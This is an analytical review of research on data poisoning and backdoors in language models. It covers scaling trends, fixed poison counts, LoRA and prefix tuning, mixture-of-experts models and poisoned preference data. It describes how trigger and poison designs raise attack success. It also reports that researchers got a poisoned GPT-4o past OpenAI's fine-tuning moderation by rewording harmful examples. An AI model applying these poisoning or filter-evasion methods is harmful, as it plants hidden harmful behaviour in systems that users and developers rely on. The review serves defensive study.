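Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that three sizes of one model are too few to establish a general trend. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight series: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 1, Gemma 2, Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5. All had been through safety training.

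Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. There were three kinds of poison:

- **Harmful answers.** The model gives helpful answers to dangerous requests. The rest of the data consists of excerpts from books.
- **Political bias.** The model gives hostile answers to questions about one politician, again among excerpts from books. This dataset represents careless data collection rather than a deliberate attack.
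- **Code backdoor.** The model writes insecure code if the prompt gives one year as the current date, and safe code if it gives the year before.

Bowen and colleagues scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and took the difference, *S*, as the amount it had learned from the poison. They then fitted a regression of the form

$$S = \alpha_{\text{series}} + \gamma_{\text{rate}} + \beta \log N$$

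where *N* is the number of parameters. The first two terms absorb differences between series and between poisoning rates, so β measures how the score changes with size within a series. The table gives the results after five epochs. The last column assumes that the logarithm is natural.

| Poison | β | Standard error | p-value | Increase in score for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
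| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

A score of 1 means fully harmful or biased behaviour, so the effect is moderate for harmful answers and small for political bias. The estimate for the code backdoor is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

Part of this trend may reflect how well the models write rather than how easily they learn from poisoned examples. All three scores are higher when a response is more specific, more persuasive or of better quality. If a small model and a large one both agree to half of the harmful requests after poisoning, the large one will probably give more detailed answers and so score higher. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning does not correct for this, because a model that refuses scores close to zero whatever its size. The combined score makes sense as a measure of danger, but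 a separate count of refusals would be a better test of whether larger models are easier to poison.

Contrary to the overall trend, larger versions of Gemma 2 learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 96% for harmful answers, above 99.9% for political bias, and only 64% for the code backdoor. These estimates account for their having singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results. They also report that the size trend is significant for all three kinds of poison after five epochs if Gemma 2 is excluded. But removing the series that departs most from the trend is bound to strengthen it, so the regression on all eight series is the better guide.

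The reversal may be due to the smallest Gemma 2 model, which was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation could be the cause. If so, the larger Gemma 2 models may have no special protection that other developers could copy.

They offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn any behaviour, or their safety training may be easier to undo. Teaching the same models a harmless new behaviour would help to distinguish these explanations, since safety training should have little effect on how they learn it. The political bias results slightly favour the first explanation, because safety training does not usually forbid criticism of a politician.

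The size trend did not clearly weaken at lower poisoning rates, but the lowest rate tested was still 0.5%. All the open models were fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains only small added matrices, so the trend could differ when fine-tuning changes all the weights.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2024

Bowen and colleagues also tested four models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour from the harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation blocked every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on these answers. But the researchers got a poisoned GPT-4o past the moderation by rewording the harmful examples, and that model refused only 4% of harmful requests.

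The moderation was inconsistent on political bias. It allowed GPT-4o at all four poisoning rates, although the model's bias score was almost at the maximum, but blocked a GPT-4o trained only on the book excerpts. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at a poisoning rate of 2%.

These models are several generations old, and OpenAI may have changed its checks since. The results are also of little use for judging the effect of model size, because OpenAI has not published how large the models are.

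### Counting documents instead of percentages

Every model in the regression was trained on 5,000 examples. In pretraining, larger models are normally trained on more data, so a fixed amount of poison makes up a smaller share of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether this smaller share protects larger models during pretraining.

The researchers trained transformers with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, which produced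 72 models.

The measure of success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's text. An increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The same poison looks very different as a share of the smallest and largest training sets:

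| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack either model successfully. If an attack needed a fixed share of the training data, the larger model would have required about 5,400. The two models are therefore about equally vulnerable in terms of the number of documents, which is the measure that matters to an attacker who has to write and place each one. As a share of the training data, the amount of poison that was enough for the larger model was about 22 times smaller.

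### Why extra clean data offers so little protection

The formula for poisoned sightings in the translation experiments helps to explain this. With *P* poisoned examples among *N*, the poisoning rate is *P*/*N*, and *E* passes over the data in batches of *B* take *EN*/*B* updates, so

$$N_{\text{seen}} = \frac{P}{N} \cdot B \cdot \frac{EN}{B} = EP$$

Adding clean data lowers the poisoning rate, but it also adds training updates, so the model is still trained on the poisoned examples the same number of times.

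Clean data could still weaken the attack if it contained the trigger with normal continuations. If a dataset has *P* poisoned documents and *N* clean ones, and a fraction *c* of the clean documents contains the trigger, then poisoned documents make up roughly *P*/(*P* + *cN*) of all documents with the trigger. Suppose that documents average 1,000 tokens and that one clean document in 100,000 contains the trigger. The 12-billion-token dataset then has about 120 clean documents with the trigger, so 250 poisoned documents make up 68% of the documents containing it. In the 260-billion-token dataset, about 2,600 clean documents contain the trigger, and the poisoned share falls to 9%.

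The triggers in the experiment were strings that almost never appear in ordinary text, so *c* was close to zero and clean data could not dilute their effect. A near-constant number of poisoned documents may not be enough when the trigger is a common name, an everyday phrase or a topic. An attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor would need such a trigger.

The experiment could also have missed some differences between model sizes, because it only places the number of documents needed between 100 and 250 at every size. One model could need more than twice as many as another. The learning curves are some evidence against a large difference, because models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, especially with 500 documents.

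This is compatible with the finding of Bowen and colleagues that larger models learn more from poisoned data. They held the amount of data fixed, while in pretraining it grew with the model. If larger models need fewer poisoned examples but the extra clean data slightly weakens the poison's effect, the two could roughly cancel out. Results from models trained on half or twice the usual amount of data suggest that the weakening is small, but they cover only the two smaller model sizes.

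The researchers also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. Again, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when the researchers put many of them in the same batch, the model had to see more in total for the attack to succeed. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training updates on poisoned examples to learn the behavior. If so, spreading the examples through the training data would be more effective than putting the same number in one batch.

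### Fixed counts in fine-tuning

The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which hardly affected the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the training set and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

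$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to this formula, reaching an ASR of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The poisoning rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, but the attacker needs only three more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well, so these figures are approximate.

GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when it learned the switch to German through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Its ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

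The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% from 20 to 90. An experiment that trains two models at different learning rates could therefore find a large difference in vulnerability even if their architectures had no effect. This is another reason to doubt the comparison of BART and BlenderBot, whose learning rates differed by a factor of seven.

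These experiments varied the data and the training but did not compare different sizes of the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to answer harmful requests, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to its size, its learning rate or OpenAI's fine-tuning method.

### A 1-billion and an 8-billion-parameter Llama

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) compared Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a single word of agreement, so none included a harmful answer. The training data also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal.

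With about 50 poisoned examples, all three models gave the word of agreement almost every time the trigger appeared. This number was about the same for both Llama models and for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, so the poisoning rate ranged from 5% down to 0.5%.

After giving the word of agreement, the Llama models often went on to answer the harmful request, with an ASR of up to about 80%, compared with less than 15% without the trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped after that word, so its ASR was close to zero.

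Tan and colleagues attribute this difference to stronger safety training in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have learned the poison more completely than the Llama models. The poisoned examples ended after one word, and so did GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, whereas the Llama models copied the first word but not the ending. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on poisoned examples that continue with a harmless sentence would help to decide between these explanations.

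The two Llama models had similar results, but a modest effect of size would have been hard to see, because both models' ASR was close to its maximum above 50 poisoned examples and fluctuated a great deal below that. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1, so they may differ in more than size.

### Twelve models under one protocol

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, aiming to make the model mention a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever it performed a certain task, such as writing a poem. The task is the trigger, so users would activate the backdoor without knowing it.

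The table gives each model's mean ASR in per cent on the poem task, over 16 versions of the attack.

| Series | 2–4 billion | 7–9 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 30.1 | 37.1 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 33.7 | 46.5 | | |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 41.6 | 43.8 | | |
| Gemma 2 | 38.4 | 35.8 | | |
| Yi 1.5 | | 32.7 | | |
| Mistral | | 25.9 | | |

Sun and colleagues conclude that vulnerability does not depend on model size. Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack, they found a rank correlation of 0.05 between size and ASR after controlling for other factors, which could be due to chance. But they sorted the models into three size groups and combined all the families. Mistral and Yi 1.5, the only models tested without a smaller or larger version from the same family, are both in the middle group and have low ASRs, which obscures any trend across the groups.

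Within each series, the pattern looks more like the one that Bowen and colleagues found. The ASR rises from the smallest model to the next size up for both Qwen series and for Llama. It falls only for Gemma 2, which was also the exception in their regression. The increases for Qwen are fairly large, at 7 and 13 points. The changes for Llama and Gemma 2 are only 2 to 3 points and could easily be chance, since repeating the experiment with different data samples changed the results of single attacks by several points.

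Model family mattered at least as much as size. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the mean ASR ranged from 25.9% for Mistral to 46.5% for Qwen 3. Families differ in pretraining data, safety training and design, so it is impossible to tell which of these makes Mistral harder to poison. Sun and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all 12 models, which may have suited some better than others. The most effective version of the attack against Mistral still reached an ASR of 57.1%, and the other 11 models each exceeded 70% under the version that worked best against them.

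The design of the attack had an even larger effect. When the target was a fixed word, including it five times in each poisoned example instead of once raised the mean ASR from 26.0% to 57.7%. When the word appeared only once, the ASR fell from 33.7% to 11.4% as the poisoned responses grew from 100 to 1,000 words. The mean ASR also varied by task, from 38.8% for poems to 22.0% and 12.3% for two kinds of story. Sun and colleagues found that attacks worked less well on tasks with longer inputs, which leave the model less freedom in what it writes.

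Models may therefore rank differently under different versions of an attack. The effect of length also suggests that short chatbot replies could be easier to poison in this way than long documents, but these experiments did not include conversations.

### Mixture-of-experts and state-space models

In a mixture-of-experts transformer, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. This routing gives attackers something new to exploit. *BadMoE* (2025) describes a backdoor that relies on experts the task rarely uses and on triggers designed around the model's routing. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) also describes backdoors in these models, planted by adding examples that contain a trigger to the training data.

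Attackers could plausibly hide poison in the rarely used experts of a mixture-of-experts model, because an expert that handles few clean tokens also receives few clean updates to counteract the poison. However, designing a trigger around the routing requires knowledge of the model, which someone who can only plant forum posts would normally lack.

Attacks of this kind can show that a mixture-of-experts model can carry a backdoor. To find out whether it is more vulnerable than an ordinary transformer, researchers need to compare models of the same size trained on the same data, but "size" is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model. For example, a model with eight experts of 1 billion parameters each that uses two experts per token stores 8 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion at a time, excluding the parts that the experts share. A fair test would compare it with ordinary transformers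 of both 2 and 8 billion parameters, under the same poison and training schedule.

State-space models, like recurrent networks, pass a fixed-size state from token to token instead of looking back at all the earlier text. The recurrent network in the translation experiments had the lowest ASR, but it also translated worst. A fair comparison between a state-space model and a transformer would therefore need models that perform about equally well on clean conversations, as well as being matched for size and data.

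## Full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning

Many developers leave a model's weights unchanged and train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, which takes far less memory than full fine-tuning. Training on poisoned data then changes fewer parameters, but so does training on clean data to undo damage from an earlier stage.

An adapter that changes a model only slightly may learn less poison and also erase less of an old backdoor, so two papers with seemingly contradictory findings could both be right. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind of adapter, resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning. It measured how well a model learned poison placed in the fine-tuning data. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient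 Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reports that adapters are more susceptible to backdoors than full fine-tuning. It started from a model that already had a backdoor and measured how much of it survived clean fine-tuning.

### What each method trains

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

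If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*. The developer chooses the rank *r*, which is usually small, and α, which scales the update. For *d* = 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 4,096² = 16,777,216 numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model. QLoRA, used in several experiments above, is LoRA on a base model stored at lower precision.

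Prefix tuning keeps the model's weight matrices fixed and trains the vectors that each attention layer uses at extra positions, called virtual tokens, added before the input. These vectors work like an instruction to the model but do not correspond to any words. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of width 768, and each layer uses two vectors per virtual token, so 20 virtual tokens require 20 × 12 × 2 × 768 = 368,640 parameters, or about 0.3% of the model.

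### Backdoors in the fine-tuning data

Liang and colleagues analyse how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. Suppose the two examples give a layer the input vectors *h* and *h*′. The layer's contribution to this effect is $h^\top h'$ under full fine-tuning and $h^\top A^\top A\,h'$ under LoRA. If the vectors are at right angles, the first expression is zero, so full fine-tuning can change one output without affecting the other through this layer. LoRA with a rank of 8 uses the matrix *A* to project both vectors into eight dimensions, where they will usually no longer be at right angles.

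A backdoor has to change the output for triggered inputs without changing it for clean ones, so this overlap should hinder it. The analysis assumes an infinitely wide network in which *A* hardly changes during training, so it suggests what to expect in real models but doesn't guarantee it.

The main experiments used BERT-large, fine-tuned on six binary text classification tasks. Against a simple backdoor, LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some tasks and about the same on one. When the trigger was a writing style, accuracy under attack was 85.5% with LoRA and 75.3% with full fine-tuning. But when the attack worked through the instruction, accuracy fell to near 50% with both methods because the models gave almost every text the attacker's label.

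These results may not carry over to dialogue, because a chatbot has to produce a whole reply rather than choose between two labels. Liang and colleagues ran one test on a generative model, LLaMA-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, with a poisoning rate of 2%. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for three published attacks.

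| | BadNet | Sleeper Agent | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90.9 | 92.9 | 86.9 |
| LoRA | 84.8 | 88.9 | 84.8 |

All six figures correspond to whole numbers out of 99, so the gaps are probably six, four and two test prompts. All three favour LoRA, but differences this small could be chance, and a model with an ASR of 85% is still highly vulnerable. A lower poisoning rate would have left more room for the two methods to differ.

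*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge one into their model after only a quick check.

### Indiscriminate poisoning

An indiscriminate attacker wants poisoned examples to affect ordinary inputs, so the overlap that hinders a backdoor should help this attack. Liang and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of randomly chosen training examples. BERT-large lost more accuracy with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the poisoning rate. The gap was small for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and larger for two tasks that involve matching questions.

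The learning rate may explain part of this, since it was ten times higher for LoRA at its usual low rank than for full fine-tuning. LoRA normally needs a higher learning rate, so the choice is reasonable, but a high learning rate also helps a model memorise wrong labels. It is less likely to explain LoRA's advantage against backdoors, because it usually makes those easier to plant too.

They did not repeat the label-flipping test on a generative model. They note that LoRA's weakness may be hard to see when a model has far more parameters than its task needs, as a large chat model might. Cheruvu and colleagues ran experiments on chatbots, but these can't isolate the effect of using an adapter, because the only model trained with one also differed from the others in several other ways.

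### Prefix tuning on summaries and text completion

Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023) compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning on two generation tasks in *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*. The backdoor replaced the model's output with an unrelated medical passage, and they measured what share of the passage's key terms appeared in the output. They trained for 20 epochs at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, with three runs per setting.

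| | Summarisation | Text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | T5-small (encoder-decoder) | GPT-2 (decoder-only) |
| Training examples | 18,949 bills; 56,670 news articles | 9,321 Wikipedia passages; 5,884 emails |
| Virtual tokens | 50 for both datasets | 20 for Wikipedia; 50 for emails |
| Easier to poison | full fine-tuning | prefix tuning, at rates up to 5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the task determines which method is more vulnerable. But they changed the model along with the task, so the difference between T5-small and GPT-2 could equally explain the reversal. Running both models on both tasks would separate these explanations.

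How well each method learned the clean task may also matter. Without poison, the prefix-tuned T5-small wrote worse summaries than the fully fine-tuned one. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was 0.50 rather than 0.55 on bills and 0.27 rather than 0.33 on news. On text completion, the two methods had nearly equal perplexities, about 25 to 27. Prefix tuning was harder to poison only on the task where it also learned less from clean data, much like the weaker translation models and code generators. This does not explain why prefix tuning was easier to poison on text completion. Its learning rate there was 500 times higher than that of full fine-tuning, which may have contributed, although learning rates for such different parameters are hard to compare.

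Full fine-tuning and prefix tuning differed most when the trigger was a single rare string. With 10% of the bills poisoned, the fully fine-tuned model reproduced the attacker's passage perfectly, while the prefix-tuned model did not learn the backdoor. Prefix tuning did learn it when the trigger was a complete sentence, so it is not a reliable defense.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that summarisation is easier to poison than text completion, because attacks on a fully fine-tuned model needed to poison only 1% of the training examples for summarisation but at least 5% for text completion. The numbers of poisoned examples are much closer, since 1% is about 190 bills or 570 news articles and 5% is about 470 Wikipedia passages or 290 emails. Much of the apparent difference between the tasks may come from the sizes of the datasets.

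### Rank, prefix length and the amount of training

Liang and colleagues varied LoRA's rank from 4 to 512. Higher ranks made BERT-large more vulnerable to backdoors but less vulnerable to flipped labels. On film reviews, the damage from flipped labels became serious below a rank of about 16. If backdoors are the main concern, they recommend the lowest rank that still performs well on the task. Wan and colleagues similarly found, with smaller T5 models, that limiting capacity helps against some attacks and not others.

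The learning rate also complicates this comparison, because high-rank LoRA was trained at a tenth of the rate used for low-rank LoRA. The lower rate should have made backdoors harder to learn at high ranks, but they were easier to learn, so the effect of rank on backdoors is probably real. The higher rate at low ranks could account for some of the extra damage that flipped labels did there.

*Poison with Style* (2026) found the same trend for backdoors in a model that writes code. Its attack produced more insecure code as the rank rose from 4 to 32. The paper attributes this to LoRA becoming closer to full fine-tuning at higher ranks. At a rank of 512 on BERT-large, whose attention matrices have 1,024 rows and columns, *A* and *B* together have as many parameters as *W*, so LoRA no longer saves any.

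Changing the rank can also change the size of the update. If α stays at 16, the scaling factor α/*r* is 2 at a rank of 8 but 0.5 at a rank of 32. Some developers raise α in proportion to the rank, which keeps the factor constant. Two experiments on rank can therefore produce different results because of how α was set.

For prefix tuning, the number of virtual tokens plays a similar role. In the 2023 experiments, going from 30 to 50 virtual tokens clearly improved T5-small's clean summaries, and adding more made little difference. Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Generative Models Degenerate*, varied the number from 20 to 80 at a poisoning rate of 5%. They name prefix-tuning settings among the most important influences on an attack's success. But a longer prefix did not help the attack that used the single rare string, which had a success rate of about zero at every length on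 both bills and Wikipedia text.

Over the same number of epochs, adapters and full fine-tuning train on each poisoned example equally often, but they may not learn it equally fast. Liang and colleagues stopped after at most 10,000 updates of eight examples each. Their film-review dataset has about 67,000 examples and their question-pair dataset more than 360,000, so if they used the full sets, the models made little more than one pass over the first and trained on less than a quarter of the second. They single out these two tasks for LoRA's large advantage against backdoors. Part of that advantage could come from slower learning, and that part would fade with longer training. Measuring the ASR of both methods after each epoch would show whether the advantage shrinks.

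### Clean fine-tuning of a model that already has a backdoor

A developer who downloads a base model may inherit a backdoor from someone else's training. Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA by full fine-tuning on poisoned data, then fine-tuned the models on clean data with different methods. All the tasks were text classification. When LLaMA had a fixed sentence as its trigger, full fine-tuning on clean film reviews lowered the ASR to 14.19%. After LoRA, prompt tuning and two versions of P-tuning, it was 100%. (Prompt tuning and P-tuning also train vectors that act as a prompt.)

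*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) gives results for more datasets. The ASR was above 95% before clean fine-tuning. Each cell below gives two ASRs in per cent, the first after full fine-tuning and the second after LoRA.

| Model and trigger | Film reviews | Product reviews | Grammar judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6 / 99.7 | 43.2 / 92.6 | 99.6 / 100 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2 / 100 | 27.7 / 84.2 | 100 / 100 |
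| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8 / 99.7 | 46.1 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 100 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 / 87.1 | 20.3 / 98.8 | 98.3 / 99.8 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7 / 100 | 99.6 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2 / 100 | 90.2 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

LoRA never brought the ASR below 84%. Full fine-tuning was more effective but still unreliable. It lowered the ASR to below 50% in eight of the 18 cases but left it above 90% in another eight, including every case on grammar judgements. Several figures for film reviews are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

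Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of trainable parameters. In RoBERTa, the average ASR was 90.43% after the first version of P-tuning and 58.83% after the second, which trains more parameters. Fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model less when the data is familiar, as in the re-alignment of chat models with split triggers. LoRA left LLaMA with an average ASR of 99.52% when the attacker had used the developer's own dataset and 90.28% when the attacker had used a similar one.

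### Why LoRA leaves the backdoor in place

Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main problem. In their analysis of a linear classifier, the update must be strong enough to outweigh the backdoor, and it must favour the correct label without also strengthening the response to the trigger. They derive a threshold for the factor *s* = α/*r*:

$$s^\star = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

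Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of *W* and *BA*, meaning the most that each matrix can stretch an input vector. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, and ρ_eff measures how much the update favours the correct label after subtracting its response to the trigger. If *W* stretches vectors up to 50 times as much as *BA* and the two ρ values are equal, the threshold is 50. A rank of 8 with α at 16 gives a factor of only 2. (The paper's assumptions set only a minimum for the backdoor's strength, but the guarantee needs ρ_bd to be its actual strength or more.)

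The experiments fit this account. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of LoRA's update was far smaller than that of the pretrained weights in every layer. When Luong and Chen multiplied a trained LoRA update in LLaMA by increasingly large factors, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then fell sharply. Very large factors also reduced clean accuracy.

They also suggest that LoRA learns little because the poisoned model can already do much of the new task, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Before clean fine-tuning, LLaMA classified only 51% of film reviews correctly, no better than guessing. LoRA raised its accuracy to about 96% and still left the ASR at 100%.

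Their modified method, RoRA, keeps the update low-rank. During training, it randomly switches off part of the pretrained weights, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises updates that follow the main directions of those weights. After training, it scales up the update to match the pretrained weights. On LLaMA with the rare-word trigger, this lowered the ASR on film reviews from 100% to 2.31%, with an accuracy of 93.74%, so a low-rank update can suppress a backdoor.

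RoRA was less successful on grammar judgements, where RoBERTa with the sentence trigger still had an ASR of 74.90%. RoRA's results also depend on its settings. Switching off 5% of LLaMA's pretrained weights instead of 10% left an ASR of 54.13% on film reviews. As with early stopping, a developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell which setting has worked.

Luong and Chen did not test conversations, but *Poison with Style* offers some evidence from a generative model. Further fine-tuning that model on code in many popular styles lowered its backdoor's attack success rate only marginally. A comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning for cleaning a poisoned chat model would need to use the same clean conversations for both. Some of these should pair the trigger with a normal reply, like the refusals that nearly removed TinyLlama's single-topic backdoor.

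## Poisoned preference data, with and without a reward model

The attacks so far mostly plant examples for the model to imitate, but preference training uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. The simplest attack is to swap the two responses, so that the worse one is labeled as preferred. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the prompts of the swapped pairs and leaves the other pairs unchanged.

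A flipped preference pair can influence the chatbot through the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or directly, when the chatbot is trained on the pair with direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF usually trains the chatbot with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

### Two ways to use a comparison

A reward model *r* gives each response a score. Its loss on one pair is

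$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the annotator prefers *y*⁺. With scores of 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If an attacker flips the pair, the same scores give a loss of 1.31, and training raises the harmful response's score.

PPO then trains the chatbot π to maximise

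$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here the chatbot writes the responses *y* itself. The reference model π_ref is the chatbot as it was before preference training, the KL term measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the penalty for moving.

DPO works on the recorded responses, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

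Each fraction is a response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The fractions start at 1, so every pair starts with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of *y*⁺ and halves that of *y*⁻, the loss falls to 0.63.

In DPO, a flipped pair directly raises the probability of a harmful response. In PPO, it changes only the reward model, which then scores only responses the chatbot itself writes. The chatbot therefore learns the backdoor only if some PPO prompts contain the trigger and it answers some of those harmfully. Suppose 2,000 prompts contain the trigger and the chatbot answers one in 1,000 of them harmfully. One pass over the prompts would then give PPO about two harmful responses to reinforce, while DPO would train on the harmful response recorded for each of the 2,000 prompts.

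Both methods have the same mathematical optimum, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward $r$ is 1 point higher for the harmful response than for the safe ones and β is 0.1, the harmful response's odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to 96%. Any protection from PPO must therefore come from the reward model learning the poison imperfectly or from the chatbot rarely sampling harmful responses.

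### How much poison survives PPO

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured the two steps separately. They used about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic, in which annotators had tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the less harmful of two. They added a trigger to a random share of the prompts and flipped the preference labels for those pairs. The backdoor was meant to make the chatbot comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

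The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 reward models, which is the percentage of comparisons in which they gave the higher score to the response that people preferred.

| Poisoned pairs | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
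| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

If a smaller reward model reversed all its judgements, its accuracy would be about 27%. With 212 flipped preference pairs, its accuracy with the trigger had already fallen about two-thirds of the way to that level, while its accuracy without the trigger had not fallen.

Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots of both sizes with PPO against the smaller reward models, then used a clean reward model to score their replies to 224 prompts. The backdoor appeared in the chatbots at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 2,100 pairs, ten times the number that had misled the reward model. Both sizes became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate.

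At a 4% poisoning rate, the reward model's accuracy with the trigger was only 2 points higher than at 5%, so most of the resistance seems to come from the PPO stage. However, accuracy does not measure the reward model's confidence in its wrong judgements, which also grew with the poisoning rate. A larger reward for harmful replies would help PPO to learn them.

At a 3% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded after a second pass of PPO, but the backdoor was weaker than after one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the chatbot sees. But the reward model had learned from fewer flipped pairs at 3%, and the extra pass did not strengthen it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rate. An attack on a single harmful topic also succeeded at 3%, with limited effect on other topics.

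The attack depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO, because new prompts would not contain the trigger. The experiment also assumes that nobody checks the labels. The poisoned data also went into the earlier supervised fine-tuning, although Rando and Tramèr say the attack works without this.

Their score for clean behaviour may also miss some damage, because it measures harmlessness. At a poisoning rate of 10%, several of the published replies to clean prompts consist only of dots, which is harmless but useless, and users would notice.

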